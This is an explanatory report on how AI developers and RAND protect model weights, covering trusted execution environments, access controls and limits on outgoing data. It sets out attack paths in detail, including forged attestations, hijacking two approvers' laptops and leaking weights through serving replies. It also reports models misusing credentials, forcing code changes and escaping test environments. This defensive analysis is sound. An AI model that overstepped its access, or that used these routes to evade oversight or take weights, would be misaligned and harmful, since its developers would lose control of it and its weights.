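A matching result shows that the program came from the source code, but not that the source code is safe. If everyone uses the same tampered compiler, they may all get the same tampered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which speakers showed that a build process for TEE software downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

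Reproducible builds are useful even to a developer that writes and audits its own program, because a second team can repeat the build and catch a compromised build server or an engineer who changed the program after the audit.

### What attacks on TEEs mean for key release

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect data by keeping it encrypted in memory and decrypting it only when the processor needs it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that TEEs on main processors had had vulnerabilities and that nobody should expect those on GPUs to be flawless.

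Some flaws are in the processor or its firmware. Google Cloud reported a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors in October 2025, and later reported another in the firmware for TDX, Intel's technology for running whole virtual machines as TEEs. In both cases it said a fix was under way. Once a fix is available, a KMS can require it if the attestation shows the machine's firmware version.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. Academic researchers published several in October 2025. In one, called TEE.fail, they put an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory and worked out secrets from the encrypted data passing through, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations.

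Stealing a signing key is especially serious for attested key release because the attacker can then forge an attestation for an ordinary, unprotected machine. If the KMS checks only the signature and the software hashes, it will send that machine the data key. The attacker could take the signing key from a server they had bought, without entering the developer's data center.

Intel and AMD responded that these products were not designed to stop attacks requiring physical access. This is consistent with their stated threat models, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants to protect weights from data center staff. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't provide the protection against physical attacks that SL4 requires. For now, attested key release defends better against remote intruders and administrators than against a technician who has time alone with the machine.

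A developer can reduce the risk of forged attestations by having the KMS check which physical machine signed the attestation and accept only machines on the developer's list. An attacker with a signing key from another server would then fail the check. The check doesn't help if the attacker gets a key from one of the developer's own machines, so the developer still needs good physical security.

Thiergart and colleagues want stronger hardware for SL5. Each accelerator would keep its keys in a separate secure component, where the host couldn't read them, and would have an identity built into the chip by the manufacturer. Tamper protection would cover every place where the data are unencrypted, and the chip might erase the data if it detected an attack. Before accepting a delivery, developers would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the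 chips reject unsigned firmware. The group warns that chip makers take years to develop such features, so developers have to ask for them early.

### Which accelerators support confidential computing

According to elsiejang1, confidential computing could not be extended from CPUs to GPUs until 2023. The table shows the status of confidential computing on the main accelerators in 2026.

| Accelerator | Support for confidential computing |
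|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Built in |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Built in, but memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE on the main processor |
| Google TPUs, sixth generation onward | Google uses a hardened version that it considers comparable to a TEE |
| Google TPU 8tx | Advertised for confidential inference, but still "coming soon" in May 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Built-in support unconfirmed |

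NVIDIA's technology is already in use in a large consumer service, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for Apple's devices. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that it would run some of its AI features on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware as Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple said the system could operate "at a global scale", and NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs were now in use there.

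This makes the doubts that RAND and OpenAI expressed in 2024 about the technology's readiness seem outdated, at least for NVIDIA's chips. But Apple's service is meant to protect users' data, so it isn't evidence that anyone uses the same hardware to control the keys to a frontier model's weights.

#### Conflicting accounts of TPUs

elsiejang1 reports that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing, whereas Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes TPUs with similar protections. Google says that it extended its hardware security architecture to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, called Trillium. The hardened machines run only attested programs and don't let administrators log in to run commands.

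The two accounts are compatible. Google claims that its hardened TPUs have privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", which is slightly different from saying that they are TEEs. Google also describes TPUs in its own service, not a feature that any cloud customer can turn on. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed the TPU 8tx, a chip optimized for confidential inference, as "coming soon". This suggests that Google was still preparing to offer customers such a chip.

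#### Trainium

It is less certain whether Amazon's Trainium chips can attest themselves or receive encrypted weights. Programs on the main processor of Amazon's servers can run in Nitro Enclaves, which produce attestations, but this doesn't establish that the Trainium chips have either ability. Without these abilities, a developer would have to use the weaker approach of attaching the chips to a TEE on the main processor.

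This matters most for Anthropic because it uses all three companies' chips, so a single rule for releasing keys would have to accept several kinds of attestation.

### What the developers say they use

Google gives the most detailed account of a system that uses attestation to control keys, its Private AI Compute service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes a review of the system that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review, but they did not examine the AMD technology behind some of the system's TEEs.

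The system works differently from the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic:

1. The user's device has a public key for Google's frontend server, the first machine to handle the request. Keystore, Google's internal KMS, holds the matching private key.
2. The frontend server runs in a TEE and sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the service that manages tasks across Google's network.
3. Borg Prime checks the attestation and gives the server a signed token.
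4. The server shows the token to Keystore, which then carries out the decryption that the server needs to read the user's data.

Keystore doesn't check the attestation itself. According to Anderson and colleagues, it uses the private key on the server's behalf instead of handing it over. This prevents a compromised server from keeping the key. The same approach would be impractical for the weights, since a central service would have to decrypt terabytes for every node.

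The reviewers concluded that the system protects users well against malicious insiders, but that Google as a whole could still choose to expose their data. For example, Google could make Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified server. It also designs the TPUs, which have to process the data unencrypted. This limit is important for users who don't trust Google, but it would matter much less for the Gemini weights, which Google owns and mainly has to protect from outsiders and individual employees.

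Google also publishes hashes of the programs that its Private AI Compute servers use, but a hash alone doesn't reveal what a program does. Google plans to let outside experts check that the attestations include only approved programs.

In its account of Private AI Compute, Google doesn't claim that the system protects model weights. It also doesn't explain how the weights reach the TPUs or whether the machines must pass an attestation check before decrypting them. Google Cloud markets the TPU 8tx to companies and governments that run "frontier or proprietary models". This comes closer to a claim about weights, but it describes a product, not how Google serves Gemini. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework included TPUs with confidential computing only as a possible measure for its highest security level. None of these documents covers copies of Gemini on customers' premises, where Google would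 have more reason to keep the weights from the machine's owner.

In 2024, OpenAI proposed letting only authorized GPUs decrypt model weights. This would work like the list of approved machines that guards against forged attestations. With this restriction alone, an authorized GPU could still decrypt the weights while running malicious software, so a secure system would also need the attestation that OpenAI proposed alongside it.

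OpenAI has staff working on this technology. Its undated job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team that focuses on deploying key management and TEEs, including confidential computing on GPUs. The new employee would help design secure chips and deploy systems with TEEs from Amazon, Intel and AMD. The advertisement is better evidence of a serious effort than the proposal alone, but it doesn't mention which systems already use TEEs or whether they protect weights.

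Anthropic helped write a 2025 paper with the most complete public design for attested key release, but doesn't list the technique among the ten security controls in its February 2026 Risk Report. When the paper came out, its co-author Irregular called confidential computing an "emerging" way to secure weights.

None of the three developers says in these documents that it uses attested key release to protect the weights of the models it serves today, though they may use it without saying so. A customer who needs this protection would need to ask the developer whether it covers every copy of the model and who can change the policy that releases the keys.

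## Controlling which people can reach the weights

Unless a developer shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that some of its employees can still reach the weights. An attacker who takes over those employees' accounts may be able to reach the weights too. Access controls restrict which employees have access and for how long, and set what they must do to use it.

### From an employee's login to the weights

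An outsider who goes after the weights through an employee usually has to take five steps, and different controls act on each:

1. Get a credential. The attacker lures the employee to a fake login page or puts malicious software on the employee's laptop. Hardware security keys and limits on what software can run act here.
2. Use the credential. The attacker logs in, or copies a *session token*, which a laptop stores after a login so that the employee doesn't have to log in again for each request. Rules about which devices and networks can connect act here.
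3. Get permission. Most accounts can't read the weights, so the attacker needs one that can, or has to request access. Role limits and two-party authorization act here.
4. Read the weights. The attacker could take them from storage or from a node's memory, or change the serving program so that it gives them out. Expiring permissions and code review act here.
5. Copy the weights out. Storage restrictions and egress control act here.

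A dishonest employee starts at step 3 with a genuine login and an approved laptop, so the controls on the first two steps do not stop them.

Serving also creates a way around step 3. A busy service starts new nodes at all hours, and nobody can approve each one by hand, so the nodes need their own accounts that can load the weights automatically. An attacker who takes over one of these accounts doesn't need a person's approval. A description of how employees request access therefore covers only some of the ways to reach the weights.

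### What Anthropic's controls do after a theft

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists seven controls that act directly on people and their credentials. The table shows what each control does once an attacker has stolen a credential, and a likely way around it.

| Control | Effect after the theft | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | A stolen password isn't enough to log in, and a key won't work on a fake login page | Copy a session token after the employee has logged in |
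| Approved devices | The attacker can't log in to systems containing weights from another computer | Work through the employee's own laptop |
| Network rules for privileged resources | A stolen token doesn't work from outside approved networks | Work through the employee's laptop or another machine on an approved network |
| Hourly re-authentication | A stolen session on a privileged cloud account soon ends | Act within the hour, or wait for the next login |
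| Software allowlisting | Unapproved programs can't run on employees' devices | Misuse an approved program, or exploit a flaw in it |
| Two-party authorization | One account can't get access to the weights alone | Deceive the second person or take over their account |
| Storage restrictions | The attacker can't save the weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's control | Take over an account that can change the restrictions |

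The first three controls make a stolen credential hard to use except on the employee's own laptop. An attacker who controls that laptop remotely can pass the device and network checks, because the requests come from an approved device on an approved network.

Software allowlisting should make it harder to take control of the laptop. But in its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its malware detection together block "less sophisticated malware". RAND notes that attackers can also misuse software already on a machine, without adding code.

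Two-party authorization is therefore the main obstacle for an attacker who controls one laptop. According to the 2025 report, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic reasonably claimed that this makes a takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It redacted part of its description of the control in February 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether there are exceptions.

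The control also depends on the second person noticing a bad request. Anthropic's employees do a similar task when they use its coding agent, Claude Code, which usually asks the user before running a command they haven't already allowed. Anthropic reported that this check appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and users stop being careful. Requests for weights are presumably rarer, and people may take them more seriously, but an approver who sees only legitimate requests for months could become careless in the same way.

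An attacker who can change the serving program may not need permission to read the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It also requires cryptographic signatures on changes to these repositories and a designated team for each critical part. It uses Claude to help review routine changes. The other controls on its February list are network segmentation, limits on outgoing data, and central monitoring, which flags suspicious patterns in the logs.

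#### AI agents on employees' accounts

An AI agent that works on an employee's laptop can also get past the device and network checks. It can't touch a hardware key, but it may be able to use a session the employee has already opened. Anthropic reported in February that some but not all of its coding agents ran in sandboxes, and that most users automatically approved code changes and simple commands. On very rare occasions, Claude Opus 4.6 used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended or tried to force changes into the main copy of a codebase.

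By August 2026, Anthropic listed weight security, including controls it had built to stop criminals with stolen passwords, among the measures that can block harmful actions by its own models inside the company. According to rud.is, models' skill at cyberattacks was the biggest reason for changes in the August report, including those in its appendix on weight security.

### OpenAI's research machines

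The June 2024 post by OpenAI is about as detailed as Anthropic's list, but it covers research machines, not the ones that run ChatGPT.

Employees log in through Microsoft's Entra ID, an identity provider, which is a service that verifies users' identities for many other systems. It can require further verification when a login looks risky, and it checks for unusual logins and unusual uses of session tokens. These checks are more likely to catch a thief who uses a stolen token from another country than one who works through the employee's laptop during office hours.

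OpenAI built a service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to the approvers named in its policy. The policy can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. For storage that contains research weights, several people have to approve, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. If an attacker takes over an account a month after its owner finished a project, that account should therefore no longer have access.

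OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest narrower roles that cover the resource an employee is looking for. In such systems, employees who don't know exactly which permission they need tend to ask for a broad one, and a thief who takes over the account gets all of it. GPT-4 could suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relies on the employee to check the suggestion, and on the approvers too if the role requires several approvals.

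Once someone has access to the research machines, Kubernetes roles limit what they and their programs can do. For example, a researcher's role might let them start an experiment but not read the passwords that other programs use. Other Kubernetes rules restrict each program's privileges and network access. OpenAI stores passwords and similar secrets in key management services.

An attacker could try to avoid these controls by changing the infrastructure itself. OpenAI describes its infrastructure in code, and automated pipelines test and deploy that code. A pipeline often has powerful credentials, so someone who controls it may not need AccessManager. OpenAI limits who can create, trigger or get into these pipelines, and several people have to approve a change before it joins the code that OpenAI deploys. The pipelines also enforce the expected configuration, usually several times a day,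 which should undo changes an attacker makes by hand.

OpenAI added that research sometimes requires exceptions, and that other controls compensate for them. It didn't say how many exceptions it had made or whether any applied to weights. An outside security firm had tested the research environment by simulating attacks, but OpenAI didn't publish the results.

#### Serving and physical access

OpenAI's 2025 statement on its program for other governments concerns models in service. OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and wrote that nobody would get access without its direct approval. This matters most where a partner owns the data center, because the partner can't decide alone which of its staff may use OpenAI's systems.

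The promise is much less specific than the 2024 post. Approval by OpenAI could mean approval by one manager, and the promise doesn't mention whether approval expires or needs a second approver. It also doesn't explain what would stop a technician who is allowed into the building, but not into OpenAI's systems, from reaching the weights.

OpenAI's May 2024 proposal addressed physical access more directly, recommending fortified data centers with round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules, and bans on carrying data-storage devices in or out. It also suggested research into remote kill switches that could isolate a data center or wipe its data after a suspected break-in.

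### What Google DeepMind says about access

Google DeepMind has published less about how its employees get access to weights. The 2024 and 2026 versions of its framework mention possible measures, such as multi-factor login and background checks, but neither describes how an employee gets access to Gemini's weights.

In 2024, a Google DeepMind employee replied publicly to a critic who was disappointed that the framework let some people reach the weights alone at every level but the highest. The employee said the framework left out many measures from RAND's interim report because Google already used them. The employee named two from RAND's level 3, an insider-threat program and advanced red-teaming, in which skilled testers simulate serious attacks. The employee added that the list was not exhaustive and that they did not personally know the details.

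This is evidence that both programs existed in 2024, but weak evidence of how good they were. For advanced red-teaming, RAND's final report requires an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider. The reply doesn't establish whether Google's testers had all of these.

The critic also compared Google unfavorably with Anthropic, which had announced two-party control. The employee doubted that this control could stop everyone from reaching the weights on their own, because any company that rents computers from a cloud provider has to trust the provider not to look. Two-party control covers people who request access through the developer's own system, but a provider's engineer who can read a machine's memory doesn't need to make a request. Google owns its cloud, so its own administrators are in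 that position.

### RAND's access rules

RAND's rules are more specific than anything the developers have published about their own security. Even at SL2, RAND wants employees to confirm each sensitive action with a hardware key unless they have just done so, for example in the last 60 seconds. Anthropic's hourly limit for privileged cloud accounts is much looser, though Anthropic also requires a hardware key each time someone requests weights.

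| Level | Who can have access | How they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies; no outside service has access | Nobody has lasting access; two people approve changes to sensitive code; security staff review each sensitive action first |
| SL4 | No third parties at all; people with direct access go through a reliability program like the one the US uses for nuclear weapons personnel | Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least about 24 hours; no two people can get to the hardware without further approval |
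| SL5 | As SL4 | Nobody works with the system alone; nearly all work takes place in person; nobody can recover a lost key |

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limiting how many people can access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that better software interfaces could make the choice easier by letting researchers use the weights without being able to copy them.

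Such an interface is hard to build because functions that don't return the full weights can still leak them. An employee could repeatedly call a function that returns one weight until they have the whole model, or extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any measure of error they choose. RAND therefore wants the security team to certify each interface, limit its total output or put the work on an isolated network. It acknowledges that many existing research tools would fail this test because they give users the full weights.

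The next table compares RAND's SL3 rules with the controls the developers describe. "Not mentioned" means only that the developer's documents discussed in this section don't describe the control.

| RAND's rule | Anthropic | OpenAI's research machines | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting access | Access on request expires, but some accounts have had standing access | Permissions for sensitive resources expire | Not mentioned |
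| Two people approve sensitive code | Extra reviews of some changes | Several people approve infrastructure changes | Not mentioned |
| Security staff review sensitive actions | For infrastructure changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Limits on the number of people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Interfaces that prevent copying | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
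| Insider-threat program | Required of partners, as equivalent to Anthropic's own | Not mentioned | In use, according to an employee |

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to RAND's recommendations on expiring permissions and approval by several people. Neither shows that it meets RAND's SL3 rules, even for the controls it describes. For example, RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass the approval of sensitive code, whether through a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. OpenAI allows exceptions in its research environment, and in May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

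### When both laptops belong to the attacker

Two-party authorization assumes that two people make separate decisions. Suppose an attacker controls the laptops of one employee who can request access to the weights and another who can approve the request. Against the controls that Anthropic has published, the attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker has already got past the software allowlist on both laptops, perhaps through a flaw in an approved program.
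2. From the first laptop, the attacker requests access and gives a believable reason. The device and the network are both approved.
3. The system asks for the requester's hardware key. The attacker can't touch the key remotely, so they wait until the employee logs in to something else and swap in their own request. Most keys have no screen, so the employee can't see what the touch is for.
4. The attacker approves the request from the second laptop, using the same trick if the system asks for another key. The real approver may never see it.
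5. The system grants temporary access, and the attacker starts copying.

The logs would contain a request, a reason and a second employee's approval, as they would for legitimate work. The second approval would have protected the weights only by making the attacker break into another laptop. OpenAI's AccessManager has the same weakness if the attacker controls enough approvers. Monitoring might still detect the copying, and the attacker would still have to get the weights past the storage restrictions and the limits on outgoing data.

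RAND's SL3 rules would make this attack considerably harder. A member of the security team would have to review the request, so the attacker would need to deceive a third person or take over a third device. Even then, the attacker would reach only an interface that resists copying. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve a full copy.

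The attacker could instead use the two laptops to change the interface's code so that it gives out the weights. RAND designed the 24-hour wait at SL4 for this situation. Otherwise, an attacker could propose and approve a change around midnight and have the weights before anyone came to work. The wait gives colleagues a working day to notice the change and block it. The attacker may be able to hide the warnings on the two laptops but not on everyone else's. The wait doesn't apply to ordinary access requests, so a developer that copied only this rule would leave the first attack open.

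At SL5, the two laptops would be of little use, because employees have to work with the isolated system in person and under supervision, and RAND permits outside connections only for uses critical to the live service.

The size of the group matters too, because if any member can approve any other member's request, an attacker can use any two members' laptops. Suppose each laptop has a 1 percent chance of being under an attacker's control at a given time, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker controls at least two is about 1.7 percent in a group of 20, 9 percent in a group of 50 and 26 percent in a group of 100. This supports the experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people.

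This calculation could understate the risk, because break-ins at one company are seldom independent. Employees tend to have the same laptops and approved programs, so a flaw that lets an attacker take over the requester's laptop will often work on the approver's too. RAND's SL4 rules reduce this risk by requiring stripped-down devices, such as Chromebooks, for sensitive access, and continual checks of those devices for signs of a break-in.

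## Limiting what data can leave

An attacker who takes over two employees' laptops may get permission to read the weights, but still has to move terabytes of data to a machine outside the company. Egress controls restrict that transfer. They can help even after access controls fail, because they apply to all outgoing traffic, whether an employee or an impostor sends it. There are three main kinds.

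| Control | How it works | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The network blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed destinations | Sending weights straight to the attacker's server | Theft through a permitted destination |
| Rate limit | The network caps how much data can leave in a given time | Quick theft of large files | Slow theft, theft split across machines, and theft of small secrets |
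| Isolated network | The network has no connection to the internet | Direct theft over the internet | Theft on physical media, or through a connection that someone left open |

A single careless entry can defeat an allowlist. Suppose the list permits a cloud provider's storage service because the developer keeps its own files there. An attacker can open an account with the same provider and copy the weights into it without contacting any forbidden address. Anthropic's rule against saving weights to cloud storage outside its control is meant to prevent this. Malicious programs can also hide data in web address lookups, which many networks let through.

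Rate limits work only for large files, so they can't stop an attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights from a less protected place and needs to send out only the decryption key.

An isolated network can receive data through a diode, which carries data in but not out, as in RAND's 2026 design. But isolation depends on correct configuration. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and OpenAI's broke out of a controlled one.

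### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It called this control "experimental", whereas many of its other new measures followed the practice of security-conscious organizations. Its reasoning was as follows:

1. The weights of a model take up a lot of space.
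2. If the network caps outgoing traffic, a thief needs a long time to send them out.
3. During that time, unusual use of bandwidth may reveal the theft.
4. Security systems can then block the traffic before the thief has a full copy.

The size of the weights therefore helps the defender. Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of Anthropic's systems.

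To impose the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and it reported that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company can get this more immediate benefit even while its limits are too loose to stop a theft.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes a more modest claim, that the limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". It drops the word "preliminary" and the goal of catching a thief before the transfer finishes. Almost any limit would fit the new description. For example, cutting a connection from 10 gigabits per second to 1 gigabit per second would make a theft ten times slower, but two terabytes could still leave in less than five hours.

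The limits were still on Anthropic's list in August 2026, according to rud.is, though one of the redacted caveats may apply to them. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its computing clusters also block outgoing traffic by default. The two controls work well together because a rate limit can slow theft through the destinations an allowlist has to permit.

#### From rate limits to isolated networks

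In 2025, Anthropic described its bandwidth limits as a step toward isolated networks, in case it ever needed them. In the May version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might be developed. It also postponed the first phase of its research on them by four and a half months to focus on more general security improvements.

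By October 19, Anthropic was more optimistic. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap, the company had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

This plan could change how Anthropic protects weights during serving, but it is unclear which inference systems it covers. They could be systems for Anthropic's own researchers, which don't need to handle requests from the public. "Isolated" may not mean completely cut off, because the research project included "green lines", Anthropic's term for limited remote connections.

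Anthropic also said it had not focused on physical security for the prototypes. This is a significant omission for an isolated network, because carrying a storage device out of the building is one of the few remaining ways to steal the weights.

### OpenAI's offline systems and outgoing traffic

In May 2024, OpenAI called for AI systems that can work offline, but accepted that they could never be completely isolated because people need access to manage the computers. It therefore wanted designers to focus on minimizing what attackers can target and the ways they can take data out. This approach is more useful to an outside reader than the word "airgap" because it prompts them to ask about particular connections.

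OpenAI thought such isolation might suit "the most sensitive workloads". It didn't propose cutting off every machine that holds weights, and it noted in the same post that researchers as well as customers need access to weights. An offline research network would stop a thief from sending weights straight to the internet, but someone with a researcher's stolen credentials could still read them if those credentials also worked on that network.

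The allowlist that OpenAI described in June 2024 was already in use, but on its research machines. OpenAI kept the list short by using private connections to cloud services where it could. This is good practice because each entry on the list could let data out.

OpenAI described no limit on the volume of traffic to approved destinations, though it withheld the details of its detection systems. Without such a limit, a thief who found an approved destination they could use could send data as fast as the connection allowed. At 10 gigabits per second, sending two terabytes would take about 27 minutes.

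#### The July 2025 report

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security against corporate espionage, citing unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the article, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had a "deny-by-default" rule for internet connections from internal systems and had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval, in order to protect model weights.

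The two summaries agree, but both come from the same article, so they don't confirm each other. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security rather than a response to a particular incident. Its statement supports the general account but doesn't confirm each measure.

The deny-by-default rule may not have been entirely new. OpenAI had described one for its research machines a year earlier and may have extended it to more systems. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also suggests the change was gradual. It reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

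The air-gapped parts can't include the machines that answer ChatGPT users over the internet. Keeping internal systems offline also wouldn't prevent distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because anyone can collect a model's answers through the public service.

### Google DeepMind's recommendation and RAND's levels

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework recommends isolating the weights at Security Level 4, and this isolation could include any of the three egress controls. The recommendation doesn't show how Google limits the data leaving the machines that serve Gemini today.

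RAND's 2024 benchmarks are more specific. The table lists the measures most relevant to outgoing data, and each level includes those below it.

| Level | Measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Sensitive data stay inside the organization; commercial network security products |
| SL2 | Weights are stored only on servers and never travel over public or unencrypted channels; the organization monitors copies across its network |
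| SL3 | Software interfaces make copying harder; automated systems look for anomalies; each set of credentials allows a limited number of inferences |
| SL4 | Hardware limits the rate of output; the machines have fewer means of communication; specialized hardware guards every external connection |
| SL5 | Weights are on a completely isolated network, "except for production use"; even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room |

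RAND wants hardware to enforce the rate limit at SL4 because, at that level, it no longer trusts software at critical points to withstand state attackers. If a program on the serving machine enforces the limit, an attacker who takes over the machine can switch the program off. A separate device on the network cable would keep enforcing the limit unless the attacker could reconfigure it.

Anthropic's bandwidth limits therefore resemble a measure that RAND reserves for SL4, even though ASL-3 is meant to stop weaker attackers. Anthropic calls them "network-level restrictions", which suggests they operate outside the machines holding the weights. But Anthropic doesn't say whether dedicated hardware enforces them, so they may not meet the SL4 benchmark.

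The exception at SL5 covers the copies that serve the public, which RAND wanted to keep in tamperproof devices instead.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Network speeds are normally given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the size must be multiplied by eight. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second, sending them takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

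A thief may not need to send all two terabytes. If the developer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, the thief can first round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which reduces the model to a half or a quarter of its size. The rounded model may perform somewhat worse.

| Size of the copy | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
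| 2 terabytes (16-bit weights) | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 1 terabyte (8-bit weights) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 500 gigabytes (4-bit weights) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

Whether any of these times is long enough depends on how quickly the security team can notice a theft and stop it. If that takes a week, the thief's total rate has to stay below about 26 megabits per second to protect the full two terabytes, or 6.6 megabits per second to protect the 4-bit version. A developer that calculates its limit from the size of the original file could therefore set it four times too high. If the developer already serves the model with 4-bit weights, the thief gains less by rounding them further.

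The limit also affects how easy the theft is to detect. A thief who uses all available bandwidth may trigger an alarm, while one who sends data slowly blends in with normal traffic but has to stay hidden for longer. Lowering the limit makes fast theft less attractive but does little against a thief who can remain undetected for months.

### Why serving is harder to restrict than storage

A storage system only needs to send weights to the developer's own machines, so the developer can block all of its traffic to the internet. Connections inside the data center have to be fast, because a new serving machine would take 18.5 days to load two terabytes at 10 megabits per second. The strict limit therefore has to apply where the internal network connects to the internet. A thief can look for any machine on the internal network with a less restricted connection to the internet.

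An allowlist can restrict serving machines to communicating with the gateway, but the gateway has to reply to every customer. A thief who has taken over a serving machine can send it requests from an ordinary customer account and have it put pieces of the weights in the replies. The allowlist doesn't stop this because all the data go to permitted destinations.

Stealing two terabytes at 4,000 bytes per reply takes 500 million replies. A limit per account slows this down. If each account can receive 10,000 replies a day, a thief with 1,000 accounts needs 50 days. RAND's SL3 limit on inferences per set of credentials could help, although it is meant to stop people from imitating a model through its answers. The gateway can also reject replies that don't look like normal text. A service that returns images, audio or large files gives the thief more room to hide data.

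#### A limit on the whole service

The developer might instead cap the total traffic leaving the service, but the cap has to be high enough to let all the legitimate answers through. At about 4 bytes of text per token, a service that produces a billion tokens a day sends out 4 gigabytes a day. A cap at that level would protect the weights well, since stealing two terabytes of weights would take 500 days even if the thief used the entire allowance.

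A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes, the size of two full copies of the model. A daily cap has to allow that much, so it can't protect weights of this size. Monitoring the total doesn't help much either, because a thief who spread the theft over 30 days would add about 67 gigabytes a day, or 1.7 percent, which could easily be lost in normal daily variation.

These figures count only the text. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and each piece comes with formatting. If the formatting adds 100 bytes per token, a billion tokens take up 104 gigabytes instead of 4. A cap high enough to allow for this would let two terabytes out in 19 days instead of 500. The data can be more compact between the serving machine and the gateway, so developers can set a tighter limit on that connection than on the connection to customers.

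#### A limit on each machine

A cap on each machine is more promising because one machine produces only a small share of the answers. If 10,000 machines share the trillion tokens equally, each sends out an average of 400 megabytes of text a day. If the developer allows ten times that to cope with busy periods, each machine can send 4 gigabytes a day.

| Machines the thief controls | Time to steal 2 terabytes | Time to steal 500 gigabytes |
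|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 days | 125 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 100 | 5 days | 30 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | 3 hours |

The machines hold copies of the same weights, so the thief can have each one send a different part. Taking over 100 machines isn't necessarily 100 times as hard as taking over one, because they probably run the same software and the same flaw may let the thief into all of them. A thief who controls the system that installs that software may not need a flaw.

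A cap on each machine therefore works best together with monitoring for the same small change across many machines. The developer can also compare the data leaving each machine with the number of tokens it charges customers for. Hiding the weights in extra data would create a mismatch. A thief could avoid this by hiding them in ordinary paid answers, but would have to buy 500 billion tokens, even if every byte of text could carry a byte of stolen data. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $5 million, unless the thief used other people's accounts.

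These calculations may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limits on output. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought developers could impose them with little harm to legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely restrict that work. The optimists have the stronger case for storage, small services and individual machines. The skeptics' doubts apply to very large services, where any cap low enough to stop a thief would be too low for the customers.

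### The figures a reader needs

A statement that a developer limits outgoing bandwidth means little without the following figures:

- *The size of the smallest useful copy*, after any rounding or compression. The size of the original file is not enough.
- *The limit itself*, including whether it applies to every second or to a daily average. A daily average may permit short bursts at high speed.
- *The place where the limit applies*, such as a machine, a cluster or the whole service, and the number of such units. A limit of 10 megabits per second on each of 100 machines allows a thief who controls them all to send 1 gigabit per second.
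- *The normal traffic at that place*, which shows how much room a thief has below the limit.
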